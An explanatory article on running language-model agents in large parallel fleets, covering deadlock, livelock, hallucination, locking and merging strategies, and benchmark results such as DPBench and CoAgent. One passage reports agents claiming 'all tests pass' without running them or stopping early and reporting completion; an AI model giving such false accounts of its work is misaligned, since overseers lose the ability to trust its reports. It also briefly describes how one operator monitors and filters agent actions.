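# Running language models in large parallel fleets: deadlocks, hallucinations and the work of supervising them

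## What does running a model in parallel involve, and why does scale change the problem?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces more text. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known products built on such models. After training, the model is essentially a very large file of numbers, which an operator can load onto as many computers as it can pay for. Each computer can work on many prompts at once. The model may be answering one person's tax question while translating a manual for someone else, and neither copy has access to the other's work unless an engineer arranges it.

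Companies run copies of a model side by side mainly to save time. A job that splits cleanly into pieces and would keep one copy busy for a month takes a thousand copies less than an hour. But some copies go wrong, and with a thousand of them nobody is reading all the output as they work. Copies that depend on one another can deadlock, each waiting for something another holds, and any copy can hallucinate, stating something false as fact. A person working with one copy will usually notice a standstill within minutes and may notice a false statement. It is much less clear that software and a handful of people can do the same for ten thousand copies, and that depends a good deal on the kind of parallel work the copies are doing.

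### From one instance to a fleet

An *instance* is one running copy of a model working on one prompt or task. On its own, an instance keeps nothing from one prompt to the next. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Ian Foster (2026) describes a model in this basic form as a "stateless inference engine."

An *agent* is an instance that acts in a loop, sometimes for hours. It receives a goal, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a test, and uses the result to choose the next one. Foster summarizes the difference from ordinary software as "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Engineers can inspect a conventional program's steps before it starts, but an agent works out its steps as it goes, so nobody can list in advance which files a hundred agents will try to change at the same moment.

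A language model only emits text, so other software has to turn "run the tests" into an actual test run and pass the result back. This software, called the *harness*, hands out tasks, runs tools, stores state and restarts what fails. *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* (2026) describes the one used at Abnormal AI, an email-security company, where each agent investigates an email and classifies it. If a call to the model fails temporarily, the harness retries it and keeps the work done so far. If the failures continue, it hands the investigation to a different model. When one email reaches many people at the same customer, the harness investigates it once and delivers a result to each of them. Between 30 August and 28 October 2026, it used finished results to answer about 1.04 million duplicate requests. All of this is ordinary engineering that doesn't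 require a better model, and much of the argument about fleets is over how far such engineering can go.

A *fleet*, finally, is any large number of instances or agents that one operator runs at the same time.

### Independent prompts and shared state

Suppose an archive wants subject labels on 100,000 documents. The harness gives each document to a separate instance and collects the labels at the end. These are *independent prompts*, meaning that no instance sees another's document or label. If one instance crashes, the harness reruns that document while the others continue.

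Suppose a few hundred agents edit one codebase, the collected source files of a program. One agent renames a function while another is writing a file that calls it by the old name. A third needs a test server that a fourth has reserved. Files, databases and messages that more than one agent can read or change are called *shared state*, and one agent's changes to them affect what the next agent finds. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the fleet does. Ten agents make 45 possible pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and five hundred make 124,750. Most pairs will never touch the same file, but this growth explains why an arrangement that works for ten agents may fail for five hundred.

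Agents can deadlock through their own interactions only if they share state. In a *deadlock*, one agent might have locked the file that defines the database and need the file that handles payments, while a second agent has locked the payments file and needs the database file. Each waits for the other to finish, so neither ever does. In a *livelock*, the agents stay busy but make no progress. One agent changes a file's indentation from spaces to tabs, another reverses the change because it looks like a mistake, and they repeat this until someone stops them or the budget runs out. A livelock is harder to spot because both agents appear to be working.

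Waiting is common in planned work and harmless in itself. *Crazy Agent Scale*, Wroblewski's (2026) notes on a November 2026 event for software builders, describes Intent, a system that the engineer Clement Pang helped build for directing many agents. Intent stores a project as a graph in which some tasks block others and some conflict. A task that waits for an earlier one will eventually run, provided the chain of waits does not form a circle.

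Independent prompts can also stall because of limits outside them. At Abnormal AI, the bottleneck is running the model, because the model's provider caps the rate of requests and adding workers does not raise the cap. Runs then wait in a queue, which keeps moving. Duplicate requests in that system wait for an investigation already under way, but they cannot deadlock with it because the investigation never waits for them.

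A single agent can produce a *hallucination*, meaning any false or unsupported output stated as fact, such as an expiry date reported from a contract that doesn't contain one. Agents can also make false reports about their work, such as saying "all tests pass" without having run the tests. According to Wroblewski's notes, Pang told the same event that models often stop early as if the job were finished. An agent that stops early and then reports completion has made this second kind of hallucination. When prompts are independent, a false statement usually stays in its own row of the results, but in a shared codebase the next agent may read it and build on it.

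Foster uses a distinction from the theory of computation that helps explain why deadlocks and false sentences need different remedies. A *liveness* requirement is that something good eventually happens, and a *safety* requirement is that nothing bad ever does. A deadlock violates liveness, and a timer is often enough to flag it, since an agent that has produced nothing for an hour probably needs attention. A false sentence violates the safety requirement that no false sentence leave the system. A timer doesn't help detect one, because false sentences arrive on time and look like true ones.

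### What the arithmetic predicts

If each run fails with probability $p$, the expected number of failures in $n$ runs is $np$. For example, 10,000 runs with a 0.5% failure rate would produce 50 failures on average.

If the failures are independent, the count will stay fairly close to 50 (the standard deviation is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, about 7). If they are not, the average is still 50, but the count can vary widely. For example, an ambiguous phrase in instructions that every instance receives might cause no errors on Monday's documents and thousands on Tuesday's.

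Small trials mislead because they often miss rare failures. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. At a failure rate of 0.5%, an engineer who tries a prompt twenty times by hand has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Running the same prompt on 10,000 documents produces about 50 bad results, with no indication of which ones are bad.

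For agents, the length of the task matters as well. If a task takes $s$ steps and each is right with probability $q$, the task succeeds with probability $q^s$. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a hundred-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. With a thousand such agents, each running one task, the expected number of failed tasks is 634.

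That result assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that one wrong step ruins the task. The second assumption is often too strict, because an agent can go back and repair its work after a failed test. Suppose a check catches nine in ten wrong steps and the agent repairs every one that is caught. The error rate per step then falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the hundred-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. Both camps in the debate can cite the formula, because it makes long tasks look hopeless but also makes checking look very worthwhile.

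### Fleet sizes in 2026

A single programmer typically runs only a few agents at once. On his blog, Simon Willison (2026) quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, a heavy user of parallel agents, who ran between three and eight at once in October 2025, most of them in the same folder. Willison's own record a month later was probably six, each on a separate project. Some products now divide the work among agents automatically. The makers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released in January 2026, claim it can split a task among up to 100 sub-agents and finish up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. A single shared project can involve even more agents. Writing about the browser that the software company Cursor built with agents, Willison mentions hundreds at once in one place and thousands of parallel agents in another.

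Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, September 2026) that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the main internal platform of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They took more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly one per agent every 80 seconds on average. The 30,000 is a total across the company's research and engineering, so it doesn't mean that one team of 30,000 was working on a single task.

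The largest figure comes from work in which the copies are kept apart. Cursor wrote in October 2025, in a passage Willison quotes, that training its coding model required hundreds of thousands of concurrent sandboxes, which are closed-off environments where a model can run code without affecting anything else.

A daily total can be much larger than the number of tasks running at once. Abnormal AI averaged 77,800 completed investigations a day over the month to 28 October 2026, or a little under one a second. If each took five minutes, only about 270 would be in progress at any moment.

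Fleets will probably grow, because the hardware to run them is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) includes a November estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for total computing capacity. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates that the hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. The estimate is based on projected shipments of the memory chips that AI processors need. Delays in building data centres could hold this capacity back, and the estimate does not establish that anyone will have useful work for so many agents or a way of checking what they produce.

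### Sceptics and optimists

Sceptics expect errors and stalls to increase as the fleet grows, until the people in charge cannot keep up. The premise, as Foster puts it, is that one person may be able to supervise one agent in detail, but not hundreds. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer of the security company HackerOne, made a similar point in IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026), saying that agents move too fast for a "human in the loop" to govern them. There is already some evidence of this problem at Anthropic, where human review of code has become the constraint as Claude generates more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Foster adds that failures in a group of agents are hard to trace, because each agent may have acted reasonably given the information it had, and that even the best models are unreliable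 at identifying which agent made the decisive error.

Optimists reply that nobody needs to watch every agent. They argue that structure keeps agents from interfering with one another, automatic checks catch most mistakes, and many uses can tolerate the few that remain. A historian counting themes across 100,000 labelled documents can accept 500 wrong labels if the errors are not all biased in the same direction. Anthropic's own operation is the largest example in the optimists' favour. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of those reach a person, Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* for the Indian newspaper Business Standard in September 2026. In a more extreme case, which Willison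 recounts, the AI team at the software company StrongDM builds software without looking at the code its agents write.

Anthropic's filtering numbers are impressive, but they bear only indirectly on deadlock and hallucination. In Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), the company describes the monitoring as a defence against immediate threats and against behaviour that builds up gradually across several agents. Such monitoring is unlikely to stop an agent that writes a false sentence in a progress report, or two agents that are waiting for each other. Even at a rate of one in 47,000, a billion decisions a month produce more than 21,000 blocks, because the expected count $np$ can be large when $p$ is very small.

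The camps also agree more than their slogans suggest. Foster and Aggarwal both doubt that people can watch large fleets, and both conclude that engineers should build limits into the agent's environment. Foster would put the important rules in a small, trusted program outside the model, so that a forbidden action cannot run whatever the model proposes. That looks promising for stalls, because it is easy to state a rule about which agent may hold a file and for how long. It is harder to see what rule would catch a false statement in an otherwise permitted document.

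Optimists and their critics disagree mostly about things that can be measured. An operator could give the same job to 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and count stalls and errors per finished task. A flat rate would support the optimists, since failures would grow only as fast as the useful work, while a rising rate would mean that the agents were getting in one another's way or spreading one another's mistakes. The hours that people spend per accepted task matter as much, because a low error rate is of little benefit if it takes a huge number of reviewers to achieve. Someone also has to read a random sample of the output that passed the automatic checks, because fifty escalated cases a week could come from a reliable fleet or from an unreliable one whose monitor misses most of its faults.

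## Why do agents that work at the same time deadlock?

Two agents that have each locked a file the other needs will wait forever, but only if four conditions hold at the same time. Computer scientists worked them out around 1970 for programs that competed for tape drives and printers, and they apply unchanged to agents:

- *Mutual exclusion*: only one agent can use the resource at a time.
- *Hold and wait*: an agent keeps what it already has while it waits for more.
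- *No preemption*: nobody can take a resource away from an agent that hasn't finished with it.
- *Circular wait*: each agent in a closed chain waits for something that the next one holds.

Deadlock requires all four conditions, so an engineer can prevent it by reliably removing any one of them. File locks usually create mutual exclusion and no preemption, because they keep other agents out until the holder is done. An agent that edits several files in one task adds hold and wait. Circular wait depends on which agents request which locks and when, so a fleet can run for weeks and then deadlock even though nobody changed anything that day.

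### A circle through two approval queues

The scarce resource can also be a person's attention. Suppose a company lets agents change its live systems only after two people approve each change. Dana reviews security and Luis reviews databases. Each handles one request at a time, in order of arrival, and keeps it open until they can approve or reject it. Agent A wants to release a new payments page, and agent B wants to move customer records into a new table.

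| Time | Dana's security queue | Luis's database queue |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A's request arrives and Dana opens it | B's request arrives and Luis opens it |
| 9:05 | B's request joins the queue behind A's | A's request joins the queue behind B's |
| 9:20 | Dana can't approve A's page until Luis has approved its database changes | Luis can't approve B's move until Dana has approved its access rules |

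All four conditions for deadlock hold here. Each reviewer handles one case at a time, keeps it open while waiting for a colleague, and can't send an open case back down the queue. The wait is also circular, because A needs Luis, who has B's request open, and B needs Dana, who has A's open.

Two people who share an office might sort this out by talking. With hundreds of agents filing requests, a blocked case looks like any other delay, and every other agent that needs either reviewer is stuck too. If the fleet files 30 requests an hour and the deadlock starts at 6 p.m., another 420 will have piled up by 8 a.m. A timer would flag A and B, but it would also flag every agent that is correctly waiting for a person. Faster reviewers wouldn't help, because neither has anything left to do on the open case. A second reviewer on either queue would have broken this particular deadlock.

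### Why copies reach for the same fork

The standard teaching example of deadlock is the *Dining Philosophers* problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their right at the same moment, each then waits for the left fork, which a neighbour holds.

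The philosophers can deadlock in exactly two ways, with everyone holding a right fork or everyone holding a left one. If one philosopher holds her right fork, the neighbour on that side can't have his left fork, so he can only be holding his right one. The same is true of each neighbour around the table.

A deadlock therefore requires all the philosophers to reach for the same side at once. If each of $N$ philosophers independently reaches right with probability $q$ and left otherwise, the chance that they all choose the same side in one move is $q^N + (1-q)^N$. With five philosophers, that chance is about 6% if each tosses a fair coin and about 77% if each reaches right 95% of the time.

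Copies of one model are probably closer to the second case. They have the same weights and nearly the same prompt, and each starts by seeing two free forks. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) calls the result convergent reasoning. In one run with three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, all three noted that both forks were free, mentioned the value of a consistent order, and then deadlocked by each taking the fork on their right.

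The copies were partly right to want a consistent order, which prevents deadlock if it is an order over the forks themselves. If the forks are numbered and each philosopher takes the lower number first, the one sitting between the last fork and the first has to reach the opposite way from everyone else, which prevents a circle of waiting. "Right fork first" seems just as orderly to each philosopher, but when they all follow it at the same time, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbor's.

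### What DPBench measured

In DPBench, each copy of a model plays one philosopher. At every timestep it chooses to take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it holds, or wait. A philosopher can see which forks it holds and whether the two next to it are free, but not the rest of the table. A philosopher who gets both forks eats, puts them back automatically and is hungry again. An episode lasts at most 30 timesteps.

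In simultaneous mode, all the philosophers choose at once. In sequential mode they take turns, and each sees what the others have already done. The current version of the paper gives these deadlock rates for five philosophers who can't send messages, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses:

| Player | Episodes per mode | Simultaneous, % | Sequential, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0 (11.2–46.9) | 0.0 (0.0–16.1) |
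| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0 (34.2–74.2) | 60.0 (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0 (48.1–85.5) | 25.0 (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7 (59.1–88.2) | 0.0 (0.0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0 (74.4–96.5) | 0.0 (0.0–11.4) |
| Random choices | 30 | 13.3 (5.3–29.7) | 0.0 (0.0–11.4) |

Four of the five models deadlocked far more often than a program that picked its actions at random (last row), as we would expect if agents deadlock because they behave alike. GPT-5.2's interval overlaps the random player's, so we can't conclude from 20 episodes that it deadlocked more often. It also served more meals than the random player, 0.446 per timestep against 0.303.

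Taking turns brought three of the models to zero, though it was slow. GPT-5.2's meals fell to 0.115 per timestep.

Claude and Grok are the exceptions because they waited too often. According to the action logs, Claude chose to wait in about 36% of its actions in the deadlocked episodes, compared with 11% for Gemini in the same mode. Its philosophers alternated between waiting and trying unsuccessfully to pick up forks. They never held two at once and never released the ones they had before the 30 timesteps ran out. Grok showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count these timeouts as deadlocks, although the philosophers had not formed a closed circle. Both are failures, but excessive waiting needs a different fix from a circular wait.

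### What made the deadlocks go away

One round of messages before acting didn't help. With it, Gemini's deadlock rate was 86.7% and Llama's rose to 93.3%. In the first version of the paper, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 25% to 65%. That version suggests this happened because messages arrived one timestep late, after the sender had already moved, and because copies did what they had announced only 29% to 44% of the time.

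Letting the agents discuss for three rounds before acting worked much better. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried this on Gemini, the model that had failed most, and saw no deadlocks in 20 episodes. With five rounds they saw one. The added discussion took four to five times as many calls to the model. Letting each copy remember the last three or five timesteps made no detectable difference, so the benefit seems to have come from negotiation rather than memory.

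Rewriting the instructions took less work and prevented most or all of the deadlocks. With a minimal prompt that gave the rules of the dining philosophers problem but no goal, copies of Gemini deadlocked in all 20 episodes and none of them ate. Adding a paragraph that told each copy to predict its neighbours' moves cut the deadlock rate to 5%. Telling the copies to occasionally wait a turn or two cut it to zero, and so did a rule that even-numbered philosophers always pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left.

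The ordering rule works because the philosophers can never all hold only a right fork or all hold only a left fork. Odd-numbered philosophers never take the right fork until they have the left, and even-numbered philosophers do the reverse. The rule also produced the most meals of any prompt at that table, 0.733 per timestep against 0.146 for the default. But the meals were shared unevenly, with a fairness score of 0.409 on a scale where 1 means equal portions.

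These results partly support the optimists. With the same model, adding a paragraph of text cut the deadlock rate from 90% to none observed. The paper's first version concluded that language models struggle with simultaneous coordination, while the current version attributes the deadlocks to the protocol around the models. But somebody had to know in advance that the forks were the problem and write a rule for them. In a codebase where agents work out their steps as they go, it may be much harder to identify which shared resources play the role of the forks.

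The most surprising result is that larger groups deadlocked less often. With ten philosophers instead of five, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10%, Llama's from 76.7% to 16.7% and the random player's from 13.3% to zero. I think the table's shape explains most of the drop, so I see it as weak evidence that large fleets are safer.

At this table, a deadlock requires every philosopher to be waiting for the next one, so each extra philosopher is one more who must make the same mistake. The random player's drop to zero deadlocks supports this explanation, since that player doesn't reason. In a shared codebase, two agents can deadlock if each holds a file the other needs, and adding agents creates more pairs that could do this.

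The percentages don't estimate how often working systems deadlock. The 95% figure from the paper's first version, which blog posts sometimes quote as such an estimate, came from three copies of GPT-5.2 at a table for three. The current version drops that set-up because random play deadlocks there about 60% of the time. The samples are also small, and zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. All five models date from 2025, and the tests of prompts and longer discussions used only Gemini. The scoring is strict because an episode ends as soon as every philosopher holds one fork, even though any of them could have released it on the next move.

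### Locks held for minutes

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in a more realistic setting, where the agents have different jobs and software manages the locks. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a conflicting partner task for each of five office tasks and five server-maintenance tasks, then ran every pair ten times. One method they tested was *two-phase locking*, a standard database technique. An agent takes a shared lock before it reads something, which lets others read it but not change it, and an exclusive lock before it writes. It keeps all its locks until its task is finished.

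Under this method the pairs deadlocked 0.81 times per trial on average. Agents tend to read a lot before they start, so both took shared locks on many things. When each then tried to change something the other had read, each waited for the other to release its lock. Agents also hold locks while they think, which can take minutes, whereas a database transaction holds them for milliseconds.

In one pair that Lyu and colleagues traced, agent A was repairing services that ran a faulty version of their software, while agent B was setting up a trial copy of one of those services. Both began by reading widely. After about 16 seconds, A was waiting to change a service that B had read, and B was waiting to create a copy within the range that A had read. The system detected the deadlock, cancelled B's work and restarted it. Running the two jobs at the same time took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2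 seconds one after the other.

These agents deadlocked even though there were only two of them and they had different instructions. Thinking alike made deadlock worse in the dining philosophers problem, but wide reading and long waits are enough to cause it on their own. Cursor's coding agents also had trouble with locks. Lyu and colleagues built every pair to conflict, so their 0.81, like DPBench's figures, doesn't show how often agents deadlock in real use.

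Removing the locks causes other problems. When the same pairs ran with no coordination, only 13% of trials ended in a correct state. The traced pair finished in 31.8 seconds and both agents reported success, but B had copied the faulty version before A repaired it. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fault, the *lost update*, in which two agents read the same file, each changes a different part, and whichever saves last erases the other's work. Locks are meant to prevent such errors, but they sometimes make agents wait for one another.

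### Busy agents that get nowhere

Lyu and colleagues also give a small artificial example of a livelock. Agent A must set $x$ to half of $y$, agent B must set $y$ to half of $x$, and the software tells each agent whenever the other changes a number it relied on. If both numbers start at 8, A sets $x$ to 4, B sets $y$ to 2, A corrects $x$ to 1, B corrects $y$ to 0.5, and they never finish. Each correction is reasonable, but nobody has decided whose number comes first. If A had acted once and then B once, the job would have ended at $x=4$ and $y=2$.

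Cancelling and restarting agents can also cause livelock if the restarted agent runs into the same conflict every time. To allow for this in their tests, Lyu and colleagues ended any trial in which one agent lost its work five times in a row and counted it as a failure. Claude's turn-taking philosophers also look more like a livelock than a deadlock, because they made futile grabs. None of this shows how common livelock is in large working fleets.

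### How often coordination fails in wider tasks

Agents that share work can fail together even when none of them is stuck. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy based on more than 200 recorded multi-agent runs, was an early attempt to count such failures. Yang and colleagues report that it found popular systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks, with misalignment between agents accounting for 36.9% of failures. Those numbers are now mainly of historical interest, and "misalignment" covers far more than agents waiting for each other. Yang and colleagues argue that much of it was agents acting on out-of-date information, which is plausible but is their interpretation of other people's data.

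In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more controlled test. They split the input to each problem among 2 to 100 agents, so that no agent could solve it alone, and let them exchange messages or files. The 30 tasks ranged from simple ones, such as finding the largest number in the whole collection, to hard ones, such as sorting it. They ran 1,620 experiments on three models whose weights are public.

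The best of the three, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 61.2% success with two agents and 18.1% with a hundred. On the hardest tasks it fell from 36.2% to zero at fifty agents and above. But the problems also grew with the group, because each added agent brought its own share of data. A fairer comparison is with one agent that receives all the data at once. On the simplest tasks, a single copy of GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 96.7% on the two-agent problems to 20% on the hundred-agent ones, while the groups scored 82% and 10%. Relative to the single agent, coordination therefore lowered the success rate by 15% in the small group and by half in the large one. On the hardest tasks it lowered the rate by about half with two agents and to zero with fifty.

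Other benchmarks show similar results. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, the 15 models tested averaged 30.1% accuracy when a group had to pool its information and 80.7% when one agent had all of it. In *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, Yang, Wang and colleagues found that success in sorting tests dropped sharply as they added agents.

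In 37.2% of the runs Liu and colleagues classified, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others. This was the most common failure they saw, and it is close to the opposite of deadlock, which they did not measure. One agent in a group of a hundred answered after contacting 28 others and got 208 instead of 114. In 29.9% of runs, the agents ended with conflicting answers. Yang and colleagues add these two figures and attribute 67.1% of failures to poor synchronization, but this double-counts 67 runs that had both problems, and the percentages are shares of all classified runs, including the successful ones. Counting each run once, about 45% of classified runs had at least one of the two problems. An operator who watches only for stalled agents would miss nearly all of these failures, because the agents had finished early and submitted their answers.

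## What stops a deadlock or clears it?

Most remedies for deadlock come from databases. Yang and colleagues argue that engineers can't simply copy these remedies, because agents spend so long reasoning between reads and writes.

Suppose a hundred agents each need the same file once. If each keeps it locked for five milliseconds, as a database program might, the last in line waits half a second. If each keeps it locked for five minutes, the last waits more than eight hours. Restarting an agent also means redoing minutes of thinking, whereas a database can repeat a cancelled transaction with very little work.

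### What goes wrong without locks

An operator could avoid deadlock by using no locks, but then agents damage one another's work. In a *stale read*, an agent acts on information that has since changed. In an example from Yang and colleagues, agent A reads `utils.py`, which defines a function `f_A`, and starts writing a second file that calls `f_A`. Meanwhile, agent B renames `f_A` to `func_A`. Even if B corrects every existing call, it can't correct a file that A hasn't saved yet. A then saves its file, and the program stops with an error because `f_A` no longer exists, even though both agents acted correctly on what they had read.

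The lost update is harder to notice. Suppose agents A and B both read version 12 of `utils.py`. A speeds up one function and saves version 13. B fixes a bug in another function in its own copy of version 12, then saves the whole file as version 14. This overwrites A's change, but no error appears because the old, slower function still runs. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance.

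*Aegis OS* (2026) describes tests of both errors with three coding agents and one file. When the agents wrote straight to the shared file, the last to save erased the other two agents' features, and nothing flagged the loss in any of ten runs. When the agents worked on private copies and the software checked for conflicts before saving, it caught the conflict every time. A plain text comparison missed a renamed function because the agents had changed different lines, but running the compiler before saving caught the problem in all ten runs. A compiler can detect a missing name, but it wouldn't catch a function that keeps its name and starts returning prices in cents instead of euros.

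### Keeping the locks and managing the waits

Each remedy below removes one of the four conditions for deadlock, except the last, which makes it safer to cancel an agent.

| Remedy | Condition it removes | Result if software enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lock order | Circular wait | No deadlock |
| Leases and timeouts | No preemption | Deadlocks end after a delay |
| Search for circles of waiting | No preemption | Deadlocks end when the harness cancels an agent |
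| Version check before saving | Hold and wait | No deadlock, but some agents redo their work |
| Separate copies, merged later | Mutual exclusion | No deadlock during the work, but conflicts at the merge |
| Scheduler with a task graph | Circular wait | No deadlock if the graph has no circle |
| Compensating actions | None | Cancelled work leaves less damage |

In a *fixed lock order*, an engineer numbers every file, and the harness grants an agent a lock only if the file's number is higher than that of any file the agent already holds. This prevents a circle of waiting, because each agent in the circle would have to be waiting for a higher-numbered file than any it held, and the numbers can't keep rising all the way round. If an agent holding file 40 discovers that it also needs file 12, it has to release file 40 and lock both again in order, and file 40 may have changed in the meantime.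 Locking everything at the start avoids this, but agents would then lock far more files than they use.

A *lease* is a lock that expires, say after ten minutes, so a crashed or deadlocked agent can't keep a file forever. But a healthy agent that thinks for eleven minutes will try to write to a file that now belongs to another agent. The usual protection is to number the leases and refuse any write that carries an old number, though the late agent's work is still wasted.

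Many systems renew leases automatically as long as they receive a *heartbeat*, a regular signal that a process is still running. This handles crashes well but can prevent leases from clearing a deadlock, because both agents' processes are still running and both leases keep renewing.

A *timeout* limits how long an agent may wait before it has to release what it holds and try again. Copies of one model that start together with the same ten-minute limit will give up together and may collide again. Adding a random delay to each retry usually separates them.

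The harness can also detect deadlocks directly by keeping a *wait-for graph*, in which an arrow from A to B means that A is waiting for B, and searching it for a circle of arrows. This takes very little computing even for thousands of agents. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to teams of agents in video games. Its planner writes each wait as an explicit step, such as holding until a teammate reaches a certain point. The software checks for circles at every frame of the game and requests a new plan when it finds one.

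The graph can miss a deadlock if it leaves out a wait. An agent that has told another in a chat message "I'll start when you're done" may be waiting even though the graph has no arrow for it. A circle in the graph proves a deadlock only if nobody outside the circle can help. In the earlier example of two approval queues, a second reviewer could have helped.

Once the harness finds a deadlock, it has to choose an agent to cancel. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes how clearing one deadlock between robots can cause another that leads back to the first. Agents can get into a similar loop if the harness keeps cancelling the same one, so it should avoid cancelling an agent that has already lost its work.

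In tests by Lyu and colleagues, this waiting and restarting cancelled nearly all the benefit of parallel work. With locks and a deadlock detector, pairs of agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have working one after the other.

### Checking for changes instead of locking

Under *optimistic concurrency control*, agents take no locks while they work. When an agent is ready to save, the software checks whether anything the agent read has changed since. If nothing has changed, the software saves the work; otherwise, the agent has to start again. In the lost-update example, the software would reject B's save because B started from version 12 and the file is now at version 13.

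A stale read is harder to catch because the software has to check every file the agent read, including those the agent never changed. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a system of this kind that could detect only 26.1% of the agents' reads on one workload, so it couldn't check the rest.

The method also did badly in the tests by Lyu and colleagues. Agents abandoned work 0.95 times per trial on average, and the pairs ran slightly slower than they would have one after the other and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and operators pay for). Khan found that version checks added far fewer tokens, about 8% on one workload, while locking used up to 1.6 times as many with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lyu and colleagues tested only pairs that conflict, which is the worst case for a method that repeats work after every conflict.

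Agents conflict more often in larger fleets. Suppose each of the other agents has a chance $r$ of changing something you read while you work. With $n$ agents, the chance that you can save is $(1-r)^{n-1}$, so you need $1/(1-r)^{n-1}$ attempts on average. If $r$ is 1%, that is 1.1 attempts with ten agents, 2.7 with a hundred and about 150 with five hundred. The last figure is too high, since agents whose saves fail don't change anything for the others. Even so, optimistic control needs a codebase divided so that $r$ falls as the fleet grows.

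Some work needs neither locks nor checks. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) applies the CALM theorem from distributed computing to agents. If agents only add to the information they share, they can reach a consistent result without coordinating, but if they edit or withdraw it, they can't. A fleet that adds subject labels to an archive therefore needs no coordination, while one that rewrites a codebase does, although its agents could still record what they learn in a log that nobody edits.

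### Separate copies and the merge

Programmers already avoid most locks by working on separate copies of the code and merging them later, usually with the program Git. Geng and Neubig built a system called CAID on this practice (*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, 2026). A manager agent divides the job, and each engineer agent works in its own copy, runs tests and submits its changes. If the changes conflict with the main copy, the agent that submitted them has to resolve the conflict.

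Yang and colleagues cite CAID as evidence that concurrency control matters. The original study used two benchmarks. PaperBench asks agents to write the code for a published research paper, and Commit0-Lite asks them to write Python libraries that pass a set of tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores were:

| Setup | PaperBench, % | Commit0-Lite, % |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Several agents in one folder, told to keep apart | 55.5 | 56.1 |
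| Several agents with separate copies | 63.3 | 59.1 |

The position paper quotes only the PaperBench results, where agents sharing a folder did worse than one agent alone. On Commit0-Lite, agents sharing a folder did better than one agent, probably because its files make it clearer how to divide the work. Agents with separate copies did best on both benchmarks. They also took fewer steps than the agents sharing a folder, so extra effort doesn't explain their advantage.

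The gains were expensive. On PaperBench, two engineers with separate copies cost about twice as much as one agent and took 15% longer. On Commit0-Lite, four engineers cost four times as much and took more than twice as long, and eight scored lower than four. The parallel work saved no time because the merges still happened one at a time. These teams were also very small, so the results are weak evidence about how hundreds of agents would perform.

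Merging is much harder when two people have asked for different things. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 155 such pairs of requests. In a simplified example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants it in descending order. Each agent rewrites the same line, and the two versions work separately but fail when combined.

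Newer models alone evidently don't solve the problem of coordination. When one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 received both requests, it satisfied both in 62% of the pairs of requests that competed for the same code. Two copies working in parallel, unaware of each other, did so in 16%. On pairs that only had to agree on how their parts would connect, the success rate fell from 86% with one copy to 57% with two. Ordinary work should go better, because Mediratta and colleagues chose pairs that need coordination, and for those that competed for the same code they kept only cases where a simple merge of two correct solutions failed.

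Separate copies also aren't always possible. Lyu and colleagues note that a running server cluster or a live database often can't be duplicated and merged back.

### Deciding the order in advance

A scheduler can prevent many conflicts by starting a task only when the tasks it depends on have finished. The engineer or a planning agent draws the dependencies as a graph, and software can check it for cycles before work begins. In the renaming example, A would start writing code that uses the function only after B had finished renaming it.

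Most agent software doesn't enforce the order in which a model carries out steps. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) reports that 42 of 70 open-source projects used a plain agent loop. In such a loop, the rule that the model should run tests after changing the code appears only in the text the model reads, and no software stops the model from running the tests first.

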